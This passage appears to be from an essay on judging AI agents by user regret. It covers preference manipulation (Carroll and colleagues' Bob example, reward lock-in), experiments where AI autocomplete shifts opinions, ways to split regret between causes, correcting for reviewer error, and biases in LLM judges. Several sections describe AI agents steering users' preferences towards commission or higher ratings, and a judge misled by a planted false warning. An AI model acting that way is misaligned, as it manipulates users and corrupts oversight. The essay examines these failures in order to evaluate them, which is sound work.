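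The opposite case is easier to miss because nobody complains. An agent that earns commission on expensive hotels could gradually teach a user to want them. The user would then regret none of the bookings, because each would suit their new preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term *preference laundering* for a system that seems to serve people's wishes while shaping those wishes towards its own ends. If an AI can do this, a user's lack of regret may only mean that the AI succeeded in changing their preferences.

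### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Developers usually train an AI to collect as much *reward* as possible, and treat the reward for each action as fixed. In the model, the reward also depends on the person's *cognitive state*, which the AI's actions can change. The same action can therefore earn a low reward before the person changes and a high reward afterwards.

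In their main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob dislikes such material, so he scores seeing it at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI stops, Bob's original preferences return.

Suppose the AI maximises Bob's approval at each moment, added up over *n* steps. If it influences him every time, it loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step, for a total of

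−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1) = 100*n* − 200.

Doing nothing earns 10*n* over *n* steps. Influencing Bob earns less over two steps (0 against 20) but more over three (100 against 30), and the gap keeps growing after that. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

On these numbers, Bob's later enjoyment outweighs his first objection, but Carroll and colleagues argue that calling his conversion best on that basis assumes a point means the same to both Bobs. Comparing their scores this way also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob knew that his later self would outvote him, he could score the first exposure at −10,000, and the later Bob could raise his own scores in return.

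### Which Bob should be the judge?

The scores for ten steps depend heavily on whose preferences the evaluator uses.

| Whose preferences count | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at each moment | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Using Bob's initial preferences gives the answer most people would want here. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the AI, the AI should keep him that way under the same rule. If he changed his mind, the AI would try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging them.

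Judging an AI by a user's initial preferences doesn't even stop it from changing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition urges him to write. Derek becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps urging him on because he originally wanted to be a poet.

Judging the AI by Bob's current preferences leads it to convert him, as the sums above show. Judging it by his final preferences is worse still, because the AI then gains from converting him even if there is only one step. Yet Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles judging by final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

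The researchers compare five more standards, all of which have problems of their own.

| Standard | What the AI does with Bob, if he starts out uninfluenced | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The preferences he would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone | The AI can't help people improve on the course they were already on, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
| His current preferences, with a ban on altering how they develop | Leaves him alone | In most of the examples, the AI may do nothing at all |
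| His current preferences, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | The AI plans poorly, and still serves clickbait that costs it the user's trust later |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Every set of preferences he could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as good as no AI | Leaves him alone | When the preferences conflict sharply, the AI can never act |

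Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. Their examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would.

A second example suggests that no formula based on the scores alone will work. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudges at −100 while tired and at 100 once energised, but she becomes tired again if the AI stops nudging. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two alike. Someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must have a reason that isn't in the scores. Not everyone will think the AI should nudge Diana, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

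More recent work hasn't solved this problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the model and agrees that aligning an AI with a person has no definite meaning until someone decides which of the person's evolving preferences count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in a user's moral preferences and may ignore illegitimate ones. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the changes.

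The model also doesn't separate the causes of regret. A cognitive state includes everything that affects a person's judgment, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. Bob may have come to enjoy conspiracy theories, or he may simply believe them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it seems strange to count a new belief as a new reward function, but point out that current methods of learning what people want mix the two. An evaluator would have to separate them, for example by asking Bob whether he would still want the material if it turned out to be false.

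### Opinions that changed without people noticing

Experiments show that AI writing assistants can shift people's opinions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. Participants wrote a short essay on a disputed topic. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggested phrases of about 24 words that they could accept with a key press. The researchers had instructed the AI to favour one side.

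In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, even though they probably disagreed with the assistant more than most.

Some of these people may just have learned a good argument. To check this, the researchers gave another group the AI's arguments as a list before they wrote, and the list had a weaker effect. So the arguments alone probably don't explain the whole shift, although people may read a list less carefully than a phrase that appears in the middle of their own sentence.

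The second experiment is better evidence of change, because the researchers had recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks earlier. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of participants who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's didn't move.

Few participants seem to have noticed. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". That could just mean they found the arguments fair, but Dolan adds that most people firmly denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which most participants also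 failed to notice that the AI was biased.

People can be influenced in this way even if they never accept an idea they disagree with. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing with an opinionated assistant and found that they accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A user could therefore approve every step and still form a view they would not have formed alone.

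The effect also appears outside politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. They may have deferred to an AI they thought was competent, so this alone doesn't show that they came to see faces differently.

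People also don't reliably give an AI lower ratings for influencing them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested AI advice that was personalised in its style or to the user's situation. The personalisation changed people's behaviour but had no detectable effect on how they rated the AI. Those whose advice drew on their own situation reported feeling more influenced, so they had apparently noticed something without rating the AI lower for it. Low ratings would have been a sign that people objected, but the lack of them doesn't show that people approved. Some may not have minded the influence, and others may not have realised how far it went.

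### Being glad of a choice that was wrong

Even people who know exactly how a choice changed them may judge it poorly. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) asks when expecting to be glad of a choice is a good reason to make it. It often is. For example, if you expect to be glad tomorrow that you worked on a paper tonight instead of seeing a film, that is probably a good reason to work on the paper.

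But if a 14-year-old chooses to conceive a child, she will love the child and be glad she did, even if she recognises that waiting would have been much better for her. Harman thinks this later preference would be entirely reasonable, but that the girl should still wait. Harman uses "glad" to mean a considered preference for what happened rather than a warm feeling. Regret in an evaluation is likewise a judgment.

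The reasoning fails because it relies on the principle that if you will reasonably prefer something later, without being worse informed or a worse judge, you should prefer it now. A similar principle is more plausible for beliefs, because they are always judged by whether they are true, and the truth about a fact doesn't change. Reasonable preferences can change because they depend partly on whom you love and who you have become. The girl doesn't yet love a child who doesn't exist, so her later love can't justify conceiving one.

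A teenager who has a child will be glad she did, but if she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. She therefore can't use her future gladness to tell which choice is better. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely cope and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. The mother would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't. An AI could similarly earn excellent ratings for bad advice by steering users into whatever they would become most attached to.

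Harman also asks whether the argument works in reverse, so that someone could reasonably regret a choice that was right and that turned out best in every way they should care about. That would require a *reasonable aversion*, the counterpart of the mother's love. She considers a parent who accepts torture to save their child, but doubts that the parent could reasonably regret the choice, and leaves open whether reasonable aversions exist.

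The flight example doesn't answer Harman's question. In version A, the user regrets the purchase because of new facts, which the question excludes. Version B is closer to the case Harman asks about, because the user has developed an aversion to flying. But a critic could say that the user should have cared about emissions all along, in which case the flight was never best in every way that mattered. An evaluator doesn't need to resolve this, because the purchase should be judged by the user's old preferences.

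Harman still treats gladness as evidence, but it counts for little if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from attachment to someone, or arises because the person can't identify with who they would otherwise have been. Regret can also count for little when it rests on misleading evidence. If a rival agent falsely tells the user that the same ticket was on sale for 90 euros, the user will regret the purchase, but that regret isn't evidence of how well the first agent searched.

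Justifying a choice by the approval it later produces is more dangerous when an AI chooses for someone else than when people choose for themselves. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) discusses a supposedly true story about an old French clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. The clown was grateful. His father could have predicted that gratitude, but it would not have justified breaking his legs.

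Howard thinks it is a mistake to consider only the future that the choice produces, and that we should compare people's attitudes in all the relevant futures. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the son would presumably have been glad of that and horrified by the alternative.

When a company introduces a feature that might change what people want, it can observe both futures by withholding the feature from a random half of users. Some months later, it could describe each half's situation to the other and ask which they would prefer. If the users without the feature wish they had had it, the gladness of those who had it is much stronger evidence in the feature's favor. If each half prefers its own situation, gladness isn't evidence for either one. The comparison would reveal the conflict between the two Bobs, and the same conflict between the two Dianas, but it wouldn't show which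 Bob or which Diana is right.

### Four tests of a legitimate change

An evaluator therefore has to look at how the user's preferences changed. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that current frameworks can't reliably distinguish helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation by AI agents. Four questions can still help, although each is open to a serious objection.

**Did the AI disclose its influence?** The log should record whether the agent told the user that it was trying to change their mind, and who would benefit. The agent that sent articles about emissions should have mentioned any commission it earned on train tickets. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that advertisers, platform operators and tool providers can also shape what an agent does, through default settings or commercial incentives, so disclosure has to cover their influence too.

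People who know about an influence may still be unable to resist it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their opinions. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. Perhaps people can discount an argument in a conversation more easily than a phrase that completes their own sentence. Concealing an influence should therefore count against an agent, but disclosing it doesn't prove that the user was free to disagree.

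**Were the AI's claims accurate?** An evaluator can check each claim against the sources the AI had. If the user gave up flying because the AI said a flight's emissions were three times their true level, the user's new view rests on a false claim. The evaluator can give the user the correct figure and see whether they still want to avoid flying.

An agent can also mislead a user with true statements by choosing which ones to show. For example, it might show accurate articles about emissions but leave out the ones about cleaner fuels. A reviewer could search the same sources and show the user what the agent omitted. But some influence involves no claims. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the AI became more influential without offering new evidence, so a reviewer would have had nothing more to check.

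**Would the user have accepted the method of persuasion beforehand?** A user who likes flying might say, "You may show me evidence against my habits, but don't nag me or hide the other side." Those terms leave them free to reach a conclusion they would have rejected at first, which avoids the lock-in that comes from judging everything by initial preferences. The best time to ask is before any persuasion begins. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such preferences about how one's own preferences change.

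*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses a survey in which 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to decide for themselves. The rest didn't necessarily approve, since some may not have thought to mention it.

If nobody asked the user, a possible default is for the AI to correct false beliefs and leave values alone. This broadly matches the scoring rules of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency. The rules deduct five points for pressing users to abandon a value they have stated, three for subtle tactics such as unsolicited counterarguments, and seven for saying nothing about a user's factual error. The default is hard to apply to the emissions article, which may change what the user chooses by correcting a belief.

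The user's earlier self can also be wrong about the process. When tired, Diana would refuse every nudge, and a Bob who already believed in conspiracies might refuse to see any evidence against them. If the AI had already been influencing someone for years, it may also have shaped their "earlier" views about acceptable persuasion. A refusal would be safer to use as a limit on what the agent may do than as proof that a change was bad for the user.

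**Does the change last without the AI?** The developer could stop the articles for a month and then repeat the questions about flying. If the user's old preferences return, the agent was probably sustaining the new ones. The pause should cover everything the agent does to promote the change, including the order in which it lists trains and flights. A randomly chosen group of users who keep receiving the articles would show how much preferences drift without the pause.

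Bob fails this test because he reverts as soon as the AI stops. Diana fails it for the same reason, but needing regular encouragement doesn't make exercise bad for her. Harmful changes can also last. The clown went on approving of what his father did long after his father had stopped influencing him. Someone who has sold their car or lost touch with old friends under an AI's influence may also keep their new preferences because going back has become difficult. The autocomplete experiments don't show how common lasting changes are, since they measured opinions only shortly after people wrote.

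## Reaching a verdict on one case and on many

After auditing the action, questioning the user and looking for influence by the agent, an evaluator has to combine the results. The order of these steps matters because an evaluator who has read the complaint knows how the action turned out and can no longer judge it without that knowledge.

1. Audit the action without the outcome. Reviewers commit to a verdict on the log up to the moment of payment, then look for information the agent should have found. If the log is too thin to judge, they mark the audit "undetermined", which doesn't clear the agent.
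2. If the action was flawed, ask whether the user would have regretted a sound action too. If so, the developers should still fix the flaw, but it didn't cause this regret. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent needs repair can stop here.
3. Fill in the four judgments that combine the user's old and new preferences with their old and new facts. Start with what they want today. If they would still want the action, there is no regret to explain and the evaluator can stop. If they can't answer the hypothetical questions, leave those cells blank.
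4. Check whether the agent helped to change the user's preferences or beliefs. If it did so illegitimately, that is a flaw of its own, even if the booking passed the audit.
5. Assign a cause, several causes or "undetermined".

In the second step, the evaluator must specify what a sound action would have been, and should base this on the audit rather than the outcome. In version C, a sound agent would have reported the clash and asked what to do, but would not necessarily have bought the refundable ticket. If the user has answered similar warnings with "book it anyway", they would probably have lost the fare even if the agent had asked.

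The comparison should cover how the agent acted as well as the result. If a student in the study by Pochampally and colleagues would have approved the same email after a preview, the student has no complaint about the email but may still regret that the agent didn't show a preview.

For the fourth step, an evaluator could follow Sharma and colleagues, who counted an action only if users themselves linked it to the AI. This prevents false accusations, but it misses people who don't notice the AI's influence, and most participants in the autocomplete experiments apparently didn't. An evaluator with the agent's log can also check who first raised the subject and how often the agent returned to it.

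### Four users, four verdicts

The table applies the procedure to the three flight bookings.

| Step | Version A: the meeting moved | Version B: the user gave up flying | Version C: the calendar showed a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Sound | Sound | Flawed, because the agent should have reported the clash |
| Would the user regret a sound action too? | Yes, since this was one | Yes, since this was one | Probably not, since they would have waited |
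| Four judgments | The new facts alone reverse the user's answer | The new preferences alone reverse it | The new facts alone reverse it, but the agent could have had them |
| Influence by the agent | None | None, unless it sent the articles about emissions | None |
| Verdict | New facts | Changed preferences | Flawed action |

Suppose a fourth user books the same ticket for a two-day meeting. The employer unexpectedly cuts the meeting to one afternoon, and the user has since come to dislike flying. They would have flown to the shorter meeting back when they didn't mind flying, and they would still fly to a two-day meeting today. But they don't want to take a flight they dislike for one afternoon. The audit finds no flaw, and the agent had no part in either change. The verdict is that new facts and changed preferences together caused the regret, because neither would have caused it alone.

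"Undetermined" can apply to part of a verdict. If the log shows the purchase was sound, but nobody recorded what the user used to want, the evaluator can write "no flaw; facts or preferences undetermined". The developers then know they have nothing to repair, but not whether to keep offering this user flights. If the log doesn't show whether the agent could open the calendar, the uncertainty is more serious, because the evaluator can't tell whether the agent was at fault.

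### Dividing the regret between facts and preferences

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a genetics paper first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) separates two problems that people often confuse. One is finding which of two alternative causes produced a result, as with versions A and B. The other is dividing a result among causes that acted together, as they did for the fourth user.

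The evaluator could try to divide this user's regret by asking them to rate the ticket from −10 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour) in each of the four situations. These ratings are invented.

| | Facts the user had then | Facts the user has now |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences the user had then | 6 | 1 |
| Preferences the user has now | 3 | −4 |

Approval has fallen 10 points, from 6 to −4. The share of the fall due to new facts depends on which change the evaluator counts first.

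| Counted first | Points due to facts | Points due to preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 6 − 1 = 5 | 1 − (−4) = 5 |
| Preferences | 3 − (−4) = 7 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Average of the two orders | 6 | 4 |

The two orders give different results because the changes reinforce each other. The new facts alone lower approval by 5 points, and the new preferences alone lower it by 3. The remaining 2 points of the drop appear only when both have changed, so they count toward whichever change comes second. Averaging the two orders splits them equally between the changes.

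Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*, and it was first used to divide what a group of players gain by cooperating. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) applies it to a change in one person's result. For example, a credit score may change because the person's finances changed, the scoring formula changed, or both. For a user's regret, the facts correspond to the finances and the preferences to the formula.

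The method needs all four ratings, and two of them describe situations that never occurred. If *F* is the rating with only the facts changed and *P* is the rating with only the preferences changed, the points due to facts in this example are

5 + (*P* − *F*) / 2.

With ratings of 3 and 1, that gives 6. If the user had said 3 instead of 1 for the changed facts, the result would be 5. So an error of 2 points in one imagined rating moves the division by 1 point, while an error that raises both equally doesn't change it.

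### Why the average is a convention

Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only the averaging rule has. The parts add up to the whole. Listing the causes in a different order changes nothing. A cause that never changes the result gets nothing. The parts scale and add consistently, so doubling every rating doubles every part.

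These requirements are reasonable, but nothing about the user makes them compulsory. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives an example in which three factors, each equal to 1, multiply to produce a result of 1. Averaging gives each factor a third of the credit. Counting the factors in a fixed order gives all the credit to the last one. This method still satisfies several of the usual requirements, but it doesn't treat the factors equally.

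Sometimes there is a good reason to treat causes unequally. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a proposal to use only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the news about the meeting had itself put the user off flying, it would make sense to count the new facts before the changed preference, and the division would be 5 and 5.

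Kumar and colleagues also show that the division depends on what counts as a separate cause. Suppose the fourth user heard about the shorter meeting from both the employer and a colleague, and either message alone would have had the full effect. If the evaluator treats the messages as two causes, there are six orders instead of two, and the average for preferences rises from 4 points to about 4.3, even though the user's preferences and information are the same.

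Lewontin thinks it is a mistake to divide a result among its causes when those causes interact. If two bricklayers build a wall together, counting the bricks each one laid shows how much each of them did. But if one only prepares the mortar for the other, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick doesn't show who contributed more. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that methods in several sciences split a change in the same way, with one factor held at its old value and the other at its new one. He accepts the split as a description, but says it becomes a claim about causes only with further assumptions, and that choosing those assumptions is almost always partly subjective.

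Lewontin's objection is persuasive for the 2 points that need both changes, but less so for the other 8, because the user's ratings show what each change would have done alone. An evaluator should therefore report all four ratings and say that facts account for 5 to 7 of the 10 points, depending on which change is counted first. The average of 6 is useful if a developer needs one number per case, for instance to add up thousands of cases, provided everyone uses the same rule.

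Removing one cause at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Approval would have been 7 points higher without the new facts and 5 points higher without the new preferences. These add up to 12 points, but approval fell by only 10. Epidemiologists can also get totals that are too high. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, two exposures account for 16.7% and 37.5% of cancers when calculated separately, but only about 44% together.

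Percentages can also mislead when the changes have opposite effects, as Audoly and colleagues warn. Suppose a user has given up flying but learns that the airline has upgraded their seat. Their approval might fall by 8 points because the new preferences lowered it by 10 and the news raised it by 2. Preferences would then account for 125% of the fall and facts for −25%, so reporting points is clearer.

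The fall in approval should be divided only between new facts and changed preferences, with no share assigned to a flaw. Those two are changes between the booking and the regret, whereas a flaw is a failure to meet a standard when the agent acted. In version C, approval falls entirely because the user learns about the clash, and the agent is still at fault for not mentioning it.

### Correcting the total for reviewers' mistakes

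A developer with thousands of regrets will want to know what share of them involve flawed actions. Reviewers make mistakes, and these don't cancel out. Suppose, as an illustration, that reviewers label 40% of regretted actions as flawed. They catch 90% of the truly flawed actions, but also wrongly flag 25% of the sound ones. The labels then come from two sources:

labelled share = catch rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share).

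Solving for the true share gives

true share = (labelled share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = about 23%.

We can check this with 1,000 regretted actions, of which 231 were flawed. Reviewers catch about 208 of those and wrongly flag about 192 of the other 769, so they flag 400 in total. The true share of flawed actions is 23.1%, little more than half of the 40% flagged. The formula corrects only the total and can't identify which of the 400 flagged actions were sound, though nearly half were.

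Medical researchers call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978 to correct for unreliable tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. After correction, the estimated share of participants with HIV was 2.4%.

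The formula works only if reviewers make mistakes at the same rates on the new cases as on the cases used to measure those rates. If they flag only 20% of new cases when their measured false-alarm rate is 25%, the corrected share is about −8%. This impossible result may be due to chance in a small sample, or the rates may have been measured on a different kind of case. The formula also fails if reviewers flag sound and flawed actions equally often, because their labels then contain no information about which actions are flawed.

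### Measuring the error rates

To find out how often reviewers are wrong, the developer needs some cases with known answers. It can have a panel of experts examine a random sample of regretted actions at length, then give the same files to the ordinary reviewers. The sample has to include actions they would not flag, or the developer won't learn how many flaws the reviewers miss.

Another way to test reviewers is to plant flaws. A developer could take the log of a sound booking, add a calendar clash that the agent saw and ignored, and see whether reviewers notice. The developer knows the flaw is there, but planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones, which would inflate the catch rate. An expert panel judges real cases, but its verdicts may be wrong. If the panel knows the outcomes and judges unlucky bookings too harshly, a correction based on its verdicts will reproduce that bias.

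*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which applies the formula to AI models that grade other models' answers, also assumes that the checked cases are independent of the ones being counted. A developer should therefore measure the error rates on regrets other than the 1,000 it is counting, unless it uses a method designed for overlapping samples.

### Reporting the uncertainty

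The corrected share is less certain than the number of regrets suggests, because the error rates are estimates too. If reviewers labelled *n* regrets, and the developer measured the catch rate *c* on *m*₁ flawed actions and the false-alarm rate *f* on *m*₀ sound ones, the variance of the corrected share *s* is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *s*² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *s*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*c* − *f*)²,

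where *p* is the labelled share. The first term covers chance in which regrets the reviewers saw, and the other two cover chance in the error rates. With 1,000 regrets and 100 checked actions of each kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 34%. It would be wrong to report "23%" without that range.

Labelling more regrets would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would shrink the margin only from about 11 percentage points to 10. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about AI judges, which can label huge numbers of cases with little effort. It recommends checking a few cases of each kind first, then using the remaining checks where they reduce the uncertainty most. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so 200 checks would be better divided into 160 sound actions and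 40 flawed ones. In the HIV survey, about four-fifths of the variance came from having tested only 32 uninfected people, and the result was compatible with an infection rate anywhere from zero to nearly 10%.

Cases marked "undetermined" need to be handled separately because the formula only works with yes-or-no verdicts. The developer can report how many there are, then recalculate the share twice, once counting all of them as flawed and once counting none.

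### Comparing two agents

Suppose a developer releases a new agent that makes as many mistakes as the old one but explains its purchases better. Reviewers are less suspicious of it and wrongly flag only 10% of its sound actions, down from 25%. They would label about 28% of its regretted actions as flawed. If the developer corrected this figure using the old false-alarm rate, the share of flaws would seem to have dropped from 23% to about 5%, even though only the explanations had improved.

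*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example in which an AI judge ranked two models in the wrong order on biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' marks with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The gap between its rates of accepting correct and incorrect answers was 38 percentage points for Qwen but only 9 for Gemma.

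Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but left an interval too wide to be useful. A method that did better starts from each model's share of correct answers in a checked sample, and uses the judge's marks only to refine that share. It put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler therefore advises evaluators to report how well the judge did on each model, and to make weaker claims when it did badly, rather than choose the correction that gives the result they like best.

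### Comparing forecast and observed regret

An agent can also state the chance of regret before it acts. The forecast has to be specific, such as (with invented figures) "there is a 10% chance that this user, asked 30 days after the trip, would rather I had not bought this ticket". The developer can then group bookings by the stated chance and count the regrets in each group.

| Stated chance of regret | Bookings | Regrets expected | Regrets observed |
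|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 104 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 160 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 87 |

If the bookings are independent, the excess of 60 in the middle row is too large to be luck, because chance would usually keep the count within about 20 of the expected 100. But one airline strike could cause 60 regrets in a day, so the developer should first check whether the regrets share a date, an airline or an employer.

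If they don't, the agent underestimates regret for this kind of booking, but that doesn't show that the purchases were flawed. If all the regret came from cancelled trips, a true cancellation chance of 16% would be well below the break-even point of about 31%, so the cheap ticket would still be the right choice. Users' preferences may also have changed more often than the agent expected. Or users who regretted their tickets may have been more willing to answer the survey, in which case the forecast could be accurate for users as a whole.

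A close match between forecast and actual regret doesn't prove that the agent acts well. An agent that books the wrong date one time in ten and forecasts a 10% chance of regret would match perfectly. An agent that forecast the average regret rate for every user would match too, but its forecasts wouldn't help it decide when to ask before acting. An agent could also lower regret to its forecast by persuading users to be happy with their tickets.

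Separate forecasts for each cause are more informative. Suppose the agent had forecast a 1% chance of a regretted mistake for the 1,000 bookings in the middle row, or 10 in total. If the corrected share of flaws among the 160 regrets is 23%, about 37 regrets came from mistakes. The agent then makes more mistakes than it expects, and the developer should look for them. The extra mistakes account for about 27 of the 60 excess regrets, and the other 33 or so would have come from new facts or changed preferences.

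### Signs that an evaluation has gone wrong

Some problems are visible in the results without anyone reopening the cases.

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Reviewers find more flaws once they learn the outcome, without finding any new information | Outcome or hindsight bias |
| Reviewers find as many flaws in bookings that nobody regretted | A regret is no evidence of a flaw, or the reviewers find fault with everything |
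| The corrected share of flaws is negative or above 100% | The error rates come from a different kind of case |
| Hardly any case ends as "undetermined" | Reviewers are recording guesses as verdicts |
| Many verdicts of "changed preferences", but the same users go on buying the same things | The users had learned something, or reviewers are excusing the agent |
| Regret falls, but blind audits find as many flaws as before | The agent has become more persuasive, or the unhappiest users have left |

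Developers have reason to watch for too many verdicts of "changed preferences", because that verdict spares them the repairs, and perhaps refunds, that a verdict of "flawed action" would require.

The clearest of these signs is that reviewers find more flaws after learning the outcome, but it needs careful interpretation. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave supervisors cases in which a trainee doctor had failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. The oversight was the same whatever the outcome, but supervisors made an average of 2.35 criticisms when the patient did badly and 1.80 when the patient recovered. So the bias may partly be a tendency to overlook real mistakes that did no harm, and a blind review could find more flaws in successful bookings as well as fewer in unsuccessful ones. The supervisors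 also scored each trainee again after writing their comments, but this reflection didn't reliably change the scores.

Developers should remove outcomes and earlier verdicts from the files they give to AI reviewers, as they would for human reviewers, instead of telling the models to ignore them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' judgments of medical cases shifted with the outcome, much as people's do. Earlier verdicts can also sway models. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database transfer had arrived, but failed the work after reading a false warning from a supposed expert, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that, in the case tested, neither explicitly warning the model about the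 influence of earlier scores nor separately asking it to reason step by step reduced the effect.
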